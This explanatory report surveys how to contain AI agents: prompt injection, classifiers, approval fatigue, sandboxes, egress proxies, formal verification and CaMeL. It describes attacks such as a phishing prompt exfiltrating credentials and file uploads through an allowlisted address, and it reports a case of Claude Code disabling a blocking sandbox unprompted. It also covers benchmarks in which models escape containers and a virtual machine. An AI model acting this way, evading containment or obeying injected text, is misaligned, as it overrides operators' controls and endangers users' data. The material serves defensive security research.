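A new version of a model can be many times safer or several times more dangerous than the last on the same test, so an operator who upgrades the model has in effect replaced one of the controls. Testing before release doesn't remove this uncertainty. After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, says that further training can remove a model's restraint entirely.

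### Why prompt injection has no complete fix inside the model

Web developers solved a similar problem called SQL injection, named after SQL, the language most databases use. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer by pasting the name from a form into a database command. A visitor who types SQL code instead of a name can change the command and perhaps retrieve every customer's records.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a blank where the name belongs, and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to compare with the names on file, so nothing the visitor types can change the structure of the command, which makes this a worst-case guarantee. Sites still suffer SQL injection when a programmer forgets to use a parameterised query, but the mistake is in a particular line of code, and correcting that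 line removes it permanently.

A language model has no separate place for untrusted data. The system prompt, the user's request and any web page the agent reads all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and it computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to ignore instructions that come from outside, but the labels are part of the same input, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that all four agents it examined fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. An operating system, by contrast, keeps one program's memory separate from another's.

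In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. It therefore advised developers to design systems that limit the damage. A different kind of model might enforce that boundary.

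Software outside the model can restore some of the separation. Anthropic describes agents that hand untrusted text to a sub-agent, which returns structured facts instead of the raw text. If that software accepts only a date from the sub-agent, an attacker can make the sub-agent return the wrong date but can't pass an instruction to the main agent. This protection disappears if the main agent accepts free text from the sub-agent and gives it more weight than it would give a web page.

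### Classifiers

A classifier, usually a smaller model, checks what the agent reads or is about to do and blocks whatever looks dangerous. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves commands in place of the user. Anthropic reports that it misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user asked, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

If the misses are independent, an agent that tries four overeager actions has a 53% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. With ten, the chance is 84%.

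A stricter classifier would miss fewer overeager commands but raise more false alarms, which can easily outnumber correct blocks already. If one command in 1,000 is overeager, then out of 100,000 commands the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. A person who had to review these blocks might soon start approving commands without checking them.

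The classifier's 17% miss rate is a fair estimate of how many of the agent's ordinary mistakes get through. It may not hold for attacks, because an attacker who finds wording that the classifier accepts may be able to reuse it until the developer retrains the classifier.

### Human approval

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote to a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were programmers who could judge a command, but approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

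The 93% approval rate doesn't show how well users supervised the agent. If fewer than 7% of the requests were dangerous, users could have refused every dangerous one, but if they clicked without reading, they approved about 93% of the dangerous ones too. We therefore can't compare the approval rate with the classifier's 17% miss rate, or use it to tell whether auto mode is safer than the people it replaces.

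Experienced users auto-approve commands about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for signs that the agent has gone off course. Anthropic points out that this works only if users notice in time, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

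Asking users for permission less often helps. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a user who used to see 100 now sees 16 and may have the patience to read them.

Approval systems can fail by chance when a tired user clicks through a prompt, but they can also contain ordinary software flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code was processing material from the project folder before asking whether the user trusted it, so being careful at the prompt gave no extra protection. The fix delayed this processing until after the user had agreed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers this kind of gap at start-up.

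### A request that looked legitimate

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt, and the agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attack got past both the user and the model's defences. The email looked like a colleague asking for help, and the prompt read like a routine task, with the theft as one of the set-up steps.

Anthropic explains that the defences in and around the model check actions against what the user intends. Here the user had given the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The employee was no safeguard either, because the email had already fooled them. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

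Only a limit in the environment would have stopped this, because such a limit works no matter who gave the order or how reasonable it sounded. A filesystem boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach, and an egress control could have blocked the connection. Claude Code's default sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, still lets the agent read files, so the network limit matters more there.

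### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

In a process sandbox, the operating system's kernel checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection and blocks those the policy forbids. Claude Code uses the sandboxing tools Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. They add little delay, so they are practical for a program that runs hundreds of short commands.

The sandbox's hard limit fails if the kernel has a flaw or the policy allows too much. It also fails if something outside the sandbox can run commands without it. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce it, and Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. In one case that CoSAI cites, the kernel-enforced sandbox blocked Claude Code from finishing a task, and Claude Code disabled it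 without being told to.

A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "sandbox". TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a 0-to-4 scale of enforcement strength. A limit that a program can ignore, such as a setting that specifies a filter for its traffic, scores 1. A limit that the program can't bypass but an operator could reconfigure scores 2. A limit that the kernel enforces and nobody can reverse once it is in place scores 3.

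A container shares the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose everything on the machine. Operators can also undo the isolation by giving a container too much access. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that AISI found advanced models reliably escape from containers with common misconfigurations when told to, and that all the successful escapes in its benchmark used known weaknesses. For stronger isolation, CoSAI recommends either small virtual machines or gVisor, which runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host.

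A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes complete control inside it still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The host enforces two of the six main isolation mechanisms of Claude Cowork's virtual machine from outside, so those two would survive such a takeover. Folders that a user shares with the virtual machine are an obvious weak point, because a link inside one can lead to a file elsewhere on the computer. The software has to work out where the link leads before it checks permissions.

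These boundaries fail because of flaws in code or configuration. A flaw stays until someone fixes it, so one mistake can remove the protection completely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic concluded from its July incidents that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

These boundaries are also easier to test because they persist. If the sandbox blocks a forbidden connection in a test, it should block the same connection tomorrow unless somebody has changed the code or settings. A model's refusal is much weaker evidence that it will refuse the same request again. CoSAI recommends automatically checking the network and file limits before every run. These checks catch a wrong setting, but not a flaw nobody has thought to test for.

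### Network limits and missing credentials

An egress control usually uses a proxy, a program that relays the sandbox's traffic and checks each destination against the allowlist. The proxy sets a hard limit on where traffic can go if no traffic can bypass it. Data can still leave through an allowed destination, as it did from Cowork. CoSAI advises operators to treat every permitted channel as a possible leak, including the agent's connection to its own language model.

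The proxy is also software, so it can have flaws. Across Anthropic's products, the hypervisors and other standard components held up, but an allowlist proxy that the company wrote itself failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years attackers have spent testing the standard components.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox gives an even simpler guarantee. An agent that has to publish a software package would normally hold a key, which it could leak. Instead, a proxy can hold the key and add it to the agent's requests after they leave the sandbox. As long as no copy of the key is inside the sandbox, for instance in an old settings file, the agent can't leak it, whether through a careless user, an injected instruction or a workaround the agent devises. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a session token with narrower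 permissions. Revoking that token leaves the user's own credentials valid.

An agent can still misuse access without seeing the key. CoSAI describes a consumer agent in Australia that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, which didn't check whose reservation was being cancelled. The agent never left a sandbox, so a stronger sandbox wouldn't have prevented this. To limit the agent's authority, CoSAI recommends that each credential specify whose resources the agent may change and up to what amount, with a check on every request. Such a check is as hard a limit as a sandbox, but someone has to write a rule for each kind of action.

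### Three products and their blast radius

Anthropic combines these controls differently in three products, depending on what the agent needs and who uses it.

| Product | Where code runs | Blast radius | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The container | Nothing |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's computer | The local workspace | Shell commands |
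| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares | No shell commands |

The claude.ai container has no access to files on the user's computer and lasts only for the session. An agent inside it can do little damage but is of limited use for long projects. The main task is to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another.

Claude Code needs the user's files and tools, so its safety depends partly on someone who can read commands. The blast radius in the table assumes the sandbox stays on. If a user approves a command that runs outside the sandbox, the damage could extend to anything that command can reach.

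Cowork is for office workers. Anthropic didn't expect them to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that is always on. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop, which calls the model and chooses the tools, to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It says this weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

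Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect the agent to other programs, out of the virtual machine. The boundary no longer covers them, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust, as with any other software. Anthropic lists Cowork as not relying on the user, which is true of shell commands but slightly overstated for the product as a whole. Users still choose the folders and connectors, and each one they add increases the damage the agent could do. The isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch live.

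### Removing a dangerous combination of powers

No one can guarantee that a model will never obey a malicious instruction, but designers can try to make obedience harmless. In June 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed testing whether an agent has a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it away. Removing any one of the three closes that route to theft, however susceptible the model is to malicious instructions.

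Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, extends the idea to actions other than theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

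The coding agent from earlier has the full trifecta if it downloads packages from strangers, works on confidential code and can send data to a site that accepts uploads. A company could split the work into two sessions. One would download the packages on a machine without confidential code, and the other would use them on the code with no network access. A hostile instruction in a package might still take effect in the second session, but the agent there couldn't send the code out. It could still sabotage the project, because it can write to the files. Willison's test doesn't cover that risk. Meta's rule arguably does, because writing to files changes them, so the company would need to supervise the second session or be able to restore the files.

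Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things might do damage without seeing any private data. Falling back on human approval also brings back approval fatigue. Both rules target prompt injection, so they offer little protection against an agent that misbehaves on its own, like the one at the gym.

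Either rule can set a hard limit, but only if software outside the model enforces it. If a system prompt merely tells the agent not to use the network, the agent can still use it. The designer also has to recognise which input is untrusted. In the phishing exercise, the hostile text arrived as the user's own request, so a designer who counted only web pages and downloaded files as untrusted could have concluded that the agent had just two of the three powers and let it run.

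## Can a boundary be proved to hold whatever the agent does?

Testers can find holes in a boundary, but they can't show that they have found them all. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and run their own programs on it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James P. Anderson (1972) reported that every known team of testers had broken into the system it attacked. He added that even if a team failed, the Air Force still wouldn't know whether the system was secure.

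Anderson and his panel of experts therefore wanted a provably secure design. They proposed building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by one program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the first program may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

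A reference monitor has to meet three requirements. It must check every access, because a program that finds one unchecked route can ignore the list of permissions. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can edit the list can give itself any permission. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

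Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a mainframe with an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or print something, it called the operating system, which mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check didn't cover every access. The operating system couldn't be relied on to do the checking itself at those moments, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

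To certify a system, Anderson wanted a proof that an idealised model of it was secure and a demonstration that the real system matched the model.

### What a proof about a kernel covers

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. Its developers finished their main proof in 2009. It establishes functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing more. The proof is machine-checked, so a program has verified every step of the logic.

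A later proof shows that the binary code running on the processor matches the C code. Others show that the specification stops one program from changing another's data, blocking its access to resources or learning its secrets without authorisation. These proofs apply only to certain configurations of seL4, and only if the operator sets the permissions properly. If an operator gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let them change each other's data.

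The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years. Such a defect is a departure from the specification, which a valid proof rules out anyway. The defects that people found in the unverified parts, including the start-up code and the support for multiple processor cores, are more informative.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

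- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct.
- The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and nobody must have tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or behave properly.
- The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so it doesn't rule out Lampson's covert channel, in which a program signals by varying how heavily it uses the machine.

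Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, explain why some list of this kind will always remain. A proof is about a mathematical model, and the model may not match the machine. In most models of memory, a cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a row-hammer attack a program changes a cell without writing to it. Before January 2018, an engineer could also have proved that a piece of code affected only certain parts of the processor's cache. Researchers then disclosed Spectre, an attack that relies on processors running some instructions early, on a guess, and leaving traces in other parts of the cache. The proof would still have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false for real processors.

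Murray and van Oorschot agree with an earlier argument that when a system has a formal guarantee, the main doubts are about the guarantee's assumptions. This makes a reviewer's work much easier, because the assumptions are a short list and the reviewer can focus on them instead of reading the whole kernel. Understanding the guarantee still takes effort, though. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

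A verified kernel solves only part of the problem for the coding agent. The agent needs compilers and other tools written for a full operating system such as Linux. An operator would have to run that system on top of seL4, and seL4's proofs don't cover it. The kernel also can't distinguish a useful network request from one that steals data. A proof can rule out particular actions by an agent only if it is about those actions.

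### Containment verification, step by step

Moon and Varshney prove properties of the software between the model and its tools. This approach, which they call containment verification, supports claims that hold for every action the agent can issue. They write the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Suppose the coding agent has no shell and can take only two actions: "write file", which takes a path and some text, and "send request", which takes a site and some data.

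The developer first replaces the model with an oracle, a function with no code inside it. The developer specifies only that the oracle returns one of the two actions with some values filled in, so the proof has to cover both actions with any possible values. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how well the model was trained or whether someone has injected instructions into it.

The developer then writes an abstract specification, a simplified version of the software. It keeps one number, n, which counts the requests sent so far and starts at 0.

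| Action | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write file | The path is inside the project folder | The file changes |
| Send request | The site is the package site and n is below 100 | The request leaves and n goes up by 1 |
| Either one | Its condition isn't met | Nothing happens |

The policy is that every write stays inside the project folder, every request goes to the package site, and n never exceeds 100. Moon and Varshney write a policy as Π(s, a, e, s′), a statement about the state before a step (s), the action (a), the outside effect (e) and the state afterwards (s′).

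We can prove that the specification obeys the policy by checking the starting state and a single step. At the start, n is 0 and nothing has happened, so the policy holds. Now take any state in which the policy holds and n is at most 100, and let the oracle return anything. If it returns a write inside the folder, the policy allows it. If it returns a request to the package site when n is below 100, n rises to at most 100. In every other case nothing happens. The policy therefore still holds after the step, whatever the oracle returned, and the same argument applies to every later step. Testing couldn't establish this, because even if the agent had only 1,000 different actions to choose from, there would be 10^30 possible sequences of ten.

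The real software is more complicated than the specification, so the developer has to connect the two with a refinement proof. Suppose the code keeps a log of requests instead of a number. The developer declares that a state of the code matches a state of the specification when the log has n entries, and then proves three things:

- The code and the specification start in matching states.
- Whenever they are in matching states and the code takes a step, the specification can take a step with the same action and a matching effect, and they end in matching states.
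- If the specification's step obeys the policy, so does the code's.

Suppose a programmer made the code log a request only after the site had replied. While the site was down, the agent could send any number of requests. In the specification, n goes up with every request, but in the code the log would stay the same length. The states would no longer match, so Dafny would reject the proof.

The theorem follows by putting the pieces together. Take any sequence of actions that the agent might issue. The refinement proof gives a matching run of the specification with exactly the same actions. That run obeys the policy at every step, so the code does too:

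for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, ... and every step i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds

### What the theorem leaves to trust

The theorem covers only effects that pass through the two actions. Moon and Varshney therefore assume "effect exclusivity", meaning the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. This is Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every access. A forgotten network connection would break the assumption even if every step of the proof were correct.

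After the proof, the operator still has to trust:

- the policy
- the developer's account of which states and effects in the code match those in the specification
- the code that turns the model's text into one of the allowed actions
- Dafny's proof checker and its compiler, which translates the verified program into Python
- everything underneath, including Python itself, the operating system and the hardware.

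The model, its training and its prompts aren't on the list. A more capable model can't invalidate the proof by choosing cleverer actions, because the proof already covers them. Such a model could still find a flaw in something on the list, which is why Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox.

They tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, with four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a set number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. PocketFlow is too simple to show whether the method works for larger frameworks, but if it does, it could remove much of the expert labour that has made such proofs rare.

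The experiment also produced a proof that guaranteed nothing. One test agent retrieved documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had no field for documents. When the model writing the rule could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty. The rule applied to an empty list, so it was true no matter which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, and it passed all three quality checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications. In their standard set-up, where the model writes the rule without seeing the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, and the rule worked.

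A rule can also differ slightly from what its author meant. The PocketFlow theorem requires every recorded path to start with the workspace's address. If this rule only compares text, as the published code suggests, a path could satisfy it and still follow a link to a file outside the workspace.

### A filter that correctly enforced the wrong rule

The attack on Claude Cowork described earlier shows the damage a wrong rule can do. Cowork's egress filter let a user's files go to an attacker's Anthropic account because Anthropic's own address was on the allowlist. The file with the hidden instructions contained a key to that account, which Claude used for the upload.

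Proving the filter correct wouldn't have prevented this, because the filter worked as specified. If we replace the package site in the two-action example with Anthropic's service, each upload is a permitted "send request". The code matches the specification, so the theorem is true, but the files still end up in the attacker's account. A proof checker only compares the code with the policy it is given, so it can't detect that the policy's author was thinking of calls to the model and forgot that the same address also accepts files.

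Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy lets a request through only if it carries the session token the virtual machine received at the start, so it rejects requests that use a key from a file. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, so the new check is probably weaker against a break-in than the limits the host enforces from outside.

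In the two-action example, the fix adds an account to "send request" and requires it to be the user's own. Allowing functions instead of addresses is safer still, because an allowlist entry for an address grants every function there. Replacing the general "send request" action with "download package", which takes only a name from a fixed list, would let the coding agent get its packages but leave no room for a file. Even this action could leak a little, because the choice of package carries information. If the site offers a million packages, each request can reveal about 20 bits to anyone who can read the site's logs, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20. A limit of 100 requests caps the leak at about 250 bytes if we ignore timing, which is far too little for a customer database but enough for a password.

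Limiting an agent to narrow actions also makes proofs more useful. Anderson thought that even a mainframe of his day could run a secure query system if its builders were trustworthy and its users could only make queries, not write programs. An agent with a general-purpose shell can write programs, like the users he wanted to exclude.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Cowork's original filter checked where traffic was going but not where the key had come from. CaMeL, a system published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tracks the origin of every value an agent uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception after two and a half years of little progress towards a robust solution.

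CaMeL uses two models. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take, but it never receives the contents of emails, web pages or files. A quarantined model reads that material and extracts what the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a set of rules before every tool call.

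*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps: read the messages in a channel, find Bob's email address in them, and send that address the message "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the planner wrote the program without reading the messages. But the attacker can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A rule against sending messages to an address from an untrusted source would prevent this, but it would also block the task when there is no attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The user would have to supply the address or look it up in a trusted source.

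Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that in the original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, CaMeL nearly eliminated attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the same benchmark, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, and someone who knew CaMeL better might have got better results from it.

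In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners may therefore reduce this loss, though five models aren't much evidence for a trend.

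CaMeL's design limits an agent most when the agent can't predict what it will find. An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen before each click, but CaMeL doesn't let its planner do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for everything that might appear. The average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Even then, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a computer-use benchmark.

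Both teams tested only the separation of the plan and left out CaMeL's rules about data, so their figures don't include the tasks lost in cases like Bob's address. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded against one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. A buyer who wants the full protection should expect a larger drop than the 13 or 22 points that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured.

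The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on each of three agents. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the work. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request. A malicious entry in the database could make the messaging agent email the applicants' details to a stranger, even though CaMeL worked correctly in all three agents.

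On their benchmark, such attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. But the researchers proved that any such group of agents has this gap if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass on what they read. They closed the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the software refuse any instruction that contains text from a tool. After that, no attack on the benchmark succeeded, but the change lowered average task success by another 3.2 points.

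### Harm that follows the rules

Some harmful actions look exactly like useful ones. The coding agent is supposed to write files in the project folder, and the two-action policy allows a file that contains a hidden security hole just as it allows one that fixes a bug. Telling the two files apart would require judging what the text means. Moon and Varshney exclude such judgements from their method, along with questions of whether an agent is lying or manipulating someone. A developer could add a classifier to inspect each file, but that part of the protection would again be probabilistic.

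CaMeL has the same difficulty with choices that the plan allows. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack called branch steering, in which false information leads the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. For example, a sensible plan for using a website includes a step to close the cookie notice. If an advertisement imitates that notice, the agent may click on it and reach the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Rules about data are hard to apply here because the same "click" action can close a window, delete a file or log in, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers tried two defences: comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking another model for a second opinion. They built attacks aimed at both, and they consider any such defence probabilistic.

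Sometimes the user's request makes the separation impossible. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the *LLMbda Calculus* runs with CaMeL's rules switched off, the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file asked for, using any tool the agent had, so injected instructions in the file worked as well as genuine ones. CaMeL's threat model excludes a similar case, a payment that follows instructions in a document. The user has asked the agent to do what the document says, and no label on the data can show whether the document's author is honest.

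## Do sandboxes hold in tests against agents told to break out?

Few operators can prove that a sandbox is correct, so most rely on tests. The most direct test is to tell an agent in a sandbox to break out and see whether it succeeds. Researchers have tried this with containers and virtual machines, and capable agents often got out.

### Eighteen containers with a known way out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark behind AISI's finding that models reliably escape from badly configured containers. In each of its 18 scenarios, the agent works in a container inside a virtual machine, and a file on the virtual machine holds a secret phrase. The agent succeeds if it submits the exact phrase, which it should be able to read only by leaving the container. The virtual machine serves as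 the host, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach the researchers' own computers.

The agent has a shell and, in most scenarios, full administrator rights inside the container. It is told to escape, but not which weakness the designers left for it. Nobody monitors it, and its only limit is the number of tokens it may use.

An expert rated each scenario by how long a security professional would need to complete it, from level 1 (less than ten minutes) to level 5 (one to two hours). Two other experts rated the scenarios independently, and no two ratings of the same scenario differed by more than two levels. The easy scenarios mostly involve bad settings, such as a container with far too many privileges. Many of the harder ones use published flaws in container software or the Linux kernel, some known since 2016.

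The table shows how often eight of the models succeeded. Each model was due to try every scenario five times.

| Model | Token limit per run | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2.5 million | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
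| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

The paper's text reports no successes for Opus 4.5 at the top two difficulty levels, but its full results include two in one level-5 scenario. The expert difficulty ratings predict poorly how often models succeed, since Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4. However, level 4 has only two scenarios, so its percentages are based on ten runs per model.

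Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The researchers added the newer results to their paper because a model had mastered the benchmark so quickly.

Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues conclude that the agent broke its own environment while attacking it. They count this as a failure, reasoning that in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That's fair if somebody investigates, but many systems restart automatically after a crash, which gives the agent another attempt. In its worst scenario, Mythos Preview succeeded in one run out of five. At that rate, ten attempts would give it an 89% chance of escaping.

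A model may score low because it refuses or stops early, even when it could have escaped the sandbox. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5, but it stopped before using all its tokens in 92% of the runs it failed. Nearly half of all its runs contained language typical of a refusal, often requests for proof that it had permission. The model's training probably prevented some escapes, but a different prompt might bypass that training.

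### More tokens, more escapes

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The newer models had 40 times the budget of the older ones. If a tenfold increase added 15 points, the larger budget alone would add about 24. The newer models' higher scores therefore reflect both skill and budget, and the overall rates don't show how much each contributed.

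The trend is also an average over 18 scenarios. In one of them, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests the attack required a minimum amount of work. A tester who stopped short of that amount would have seen only failures and might have called the sandbox secure. In another, the successful runs ranged from short to long, so an attacker might do better with many short attempts. Neither long runs nor repeated short ones are expensive, since many of the original runs cost about a dollar.

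Knowing which weakness to exploit can replace some of this effort. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both did much better at small token budgets when the researchers gave them this hint. With more tokens, the hint made little difference to GPT-5 but roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios. A public announcement of a flaw gives an attacker much the same hint.

### Planted flaws and real ones

The designers put a flaw in every scenario, so the benchmark measures how well an agent exploits a flaw once there is one. It can't tell an operator how often real sandboxes have flaws. The operator needs both numbers:

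chance of escape = chance that the sandbox has a usable flaw × chance that the agent succeeds if it does

If one sandbox in 20 has a flaw like those in the benchmark, and an agent exploits such flaws 84% of the time, as Mythos Preview did, the chance of escape is 4.2%. That chance would rise only to 5% if the agent never failed, and would fall to 2.1% if the operator halved the number of flawed sandboxes.

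The benchmark's development offers a little evidence about accidental flaws. Its designers were security specialists building a test of containment, but models still found four ways out that the designers had left by mistake. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and the other two used a different kernel flaw from the planted one.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that the older models escaped only through known flaws. The test couldn't show whether these models were capable of finding new flaws, because an agent that can use a well-documented one has no reason to search for another.

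Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on an ordinary container alone. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine with a container inside it. Their benchmark doesn't include escapes from virtual machines, so it doesn't show how much protection this setup would give.

### A virtual machine that Dinaburg kept repairing

In August 2026, Dinaburg told an AI agent to break out of a virtual machine on his Linux computer and read a file, as he describes in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work that the security firm had early access to. The virtual machine used QEMU, a program that simulates a computer's devices, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. When the agent found known flaws, Dinaburg removed them.

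| State of the software | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel without the latest updates | One, public for a few weeks | The host froze after about an hour |
| Host kernel updated to the latest version for Debian 12 | Two in a networking library, both already fixed by its developers | Escape |
| QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source | Three new flaws and one old one in the kernel | Escape |

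The agent escaped in the second and third rounds, but in the first its attack froze the computer before it could read the file. Dinaburg counts the first round as an escape too. He is confident that the attack would have worked after some revision, which is plausible, since the agent had written the attack itself with no public example to copy.

In the second round, Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates, hadn't yet supplied the fixes for two flaws. The networking library's developers had repaired one of them without labelling it a security problem. The agent still recognised that flaw's significance and combined it with the other.

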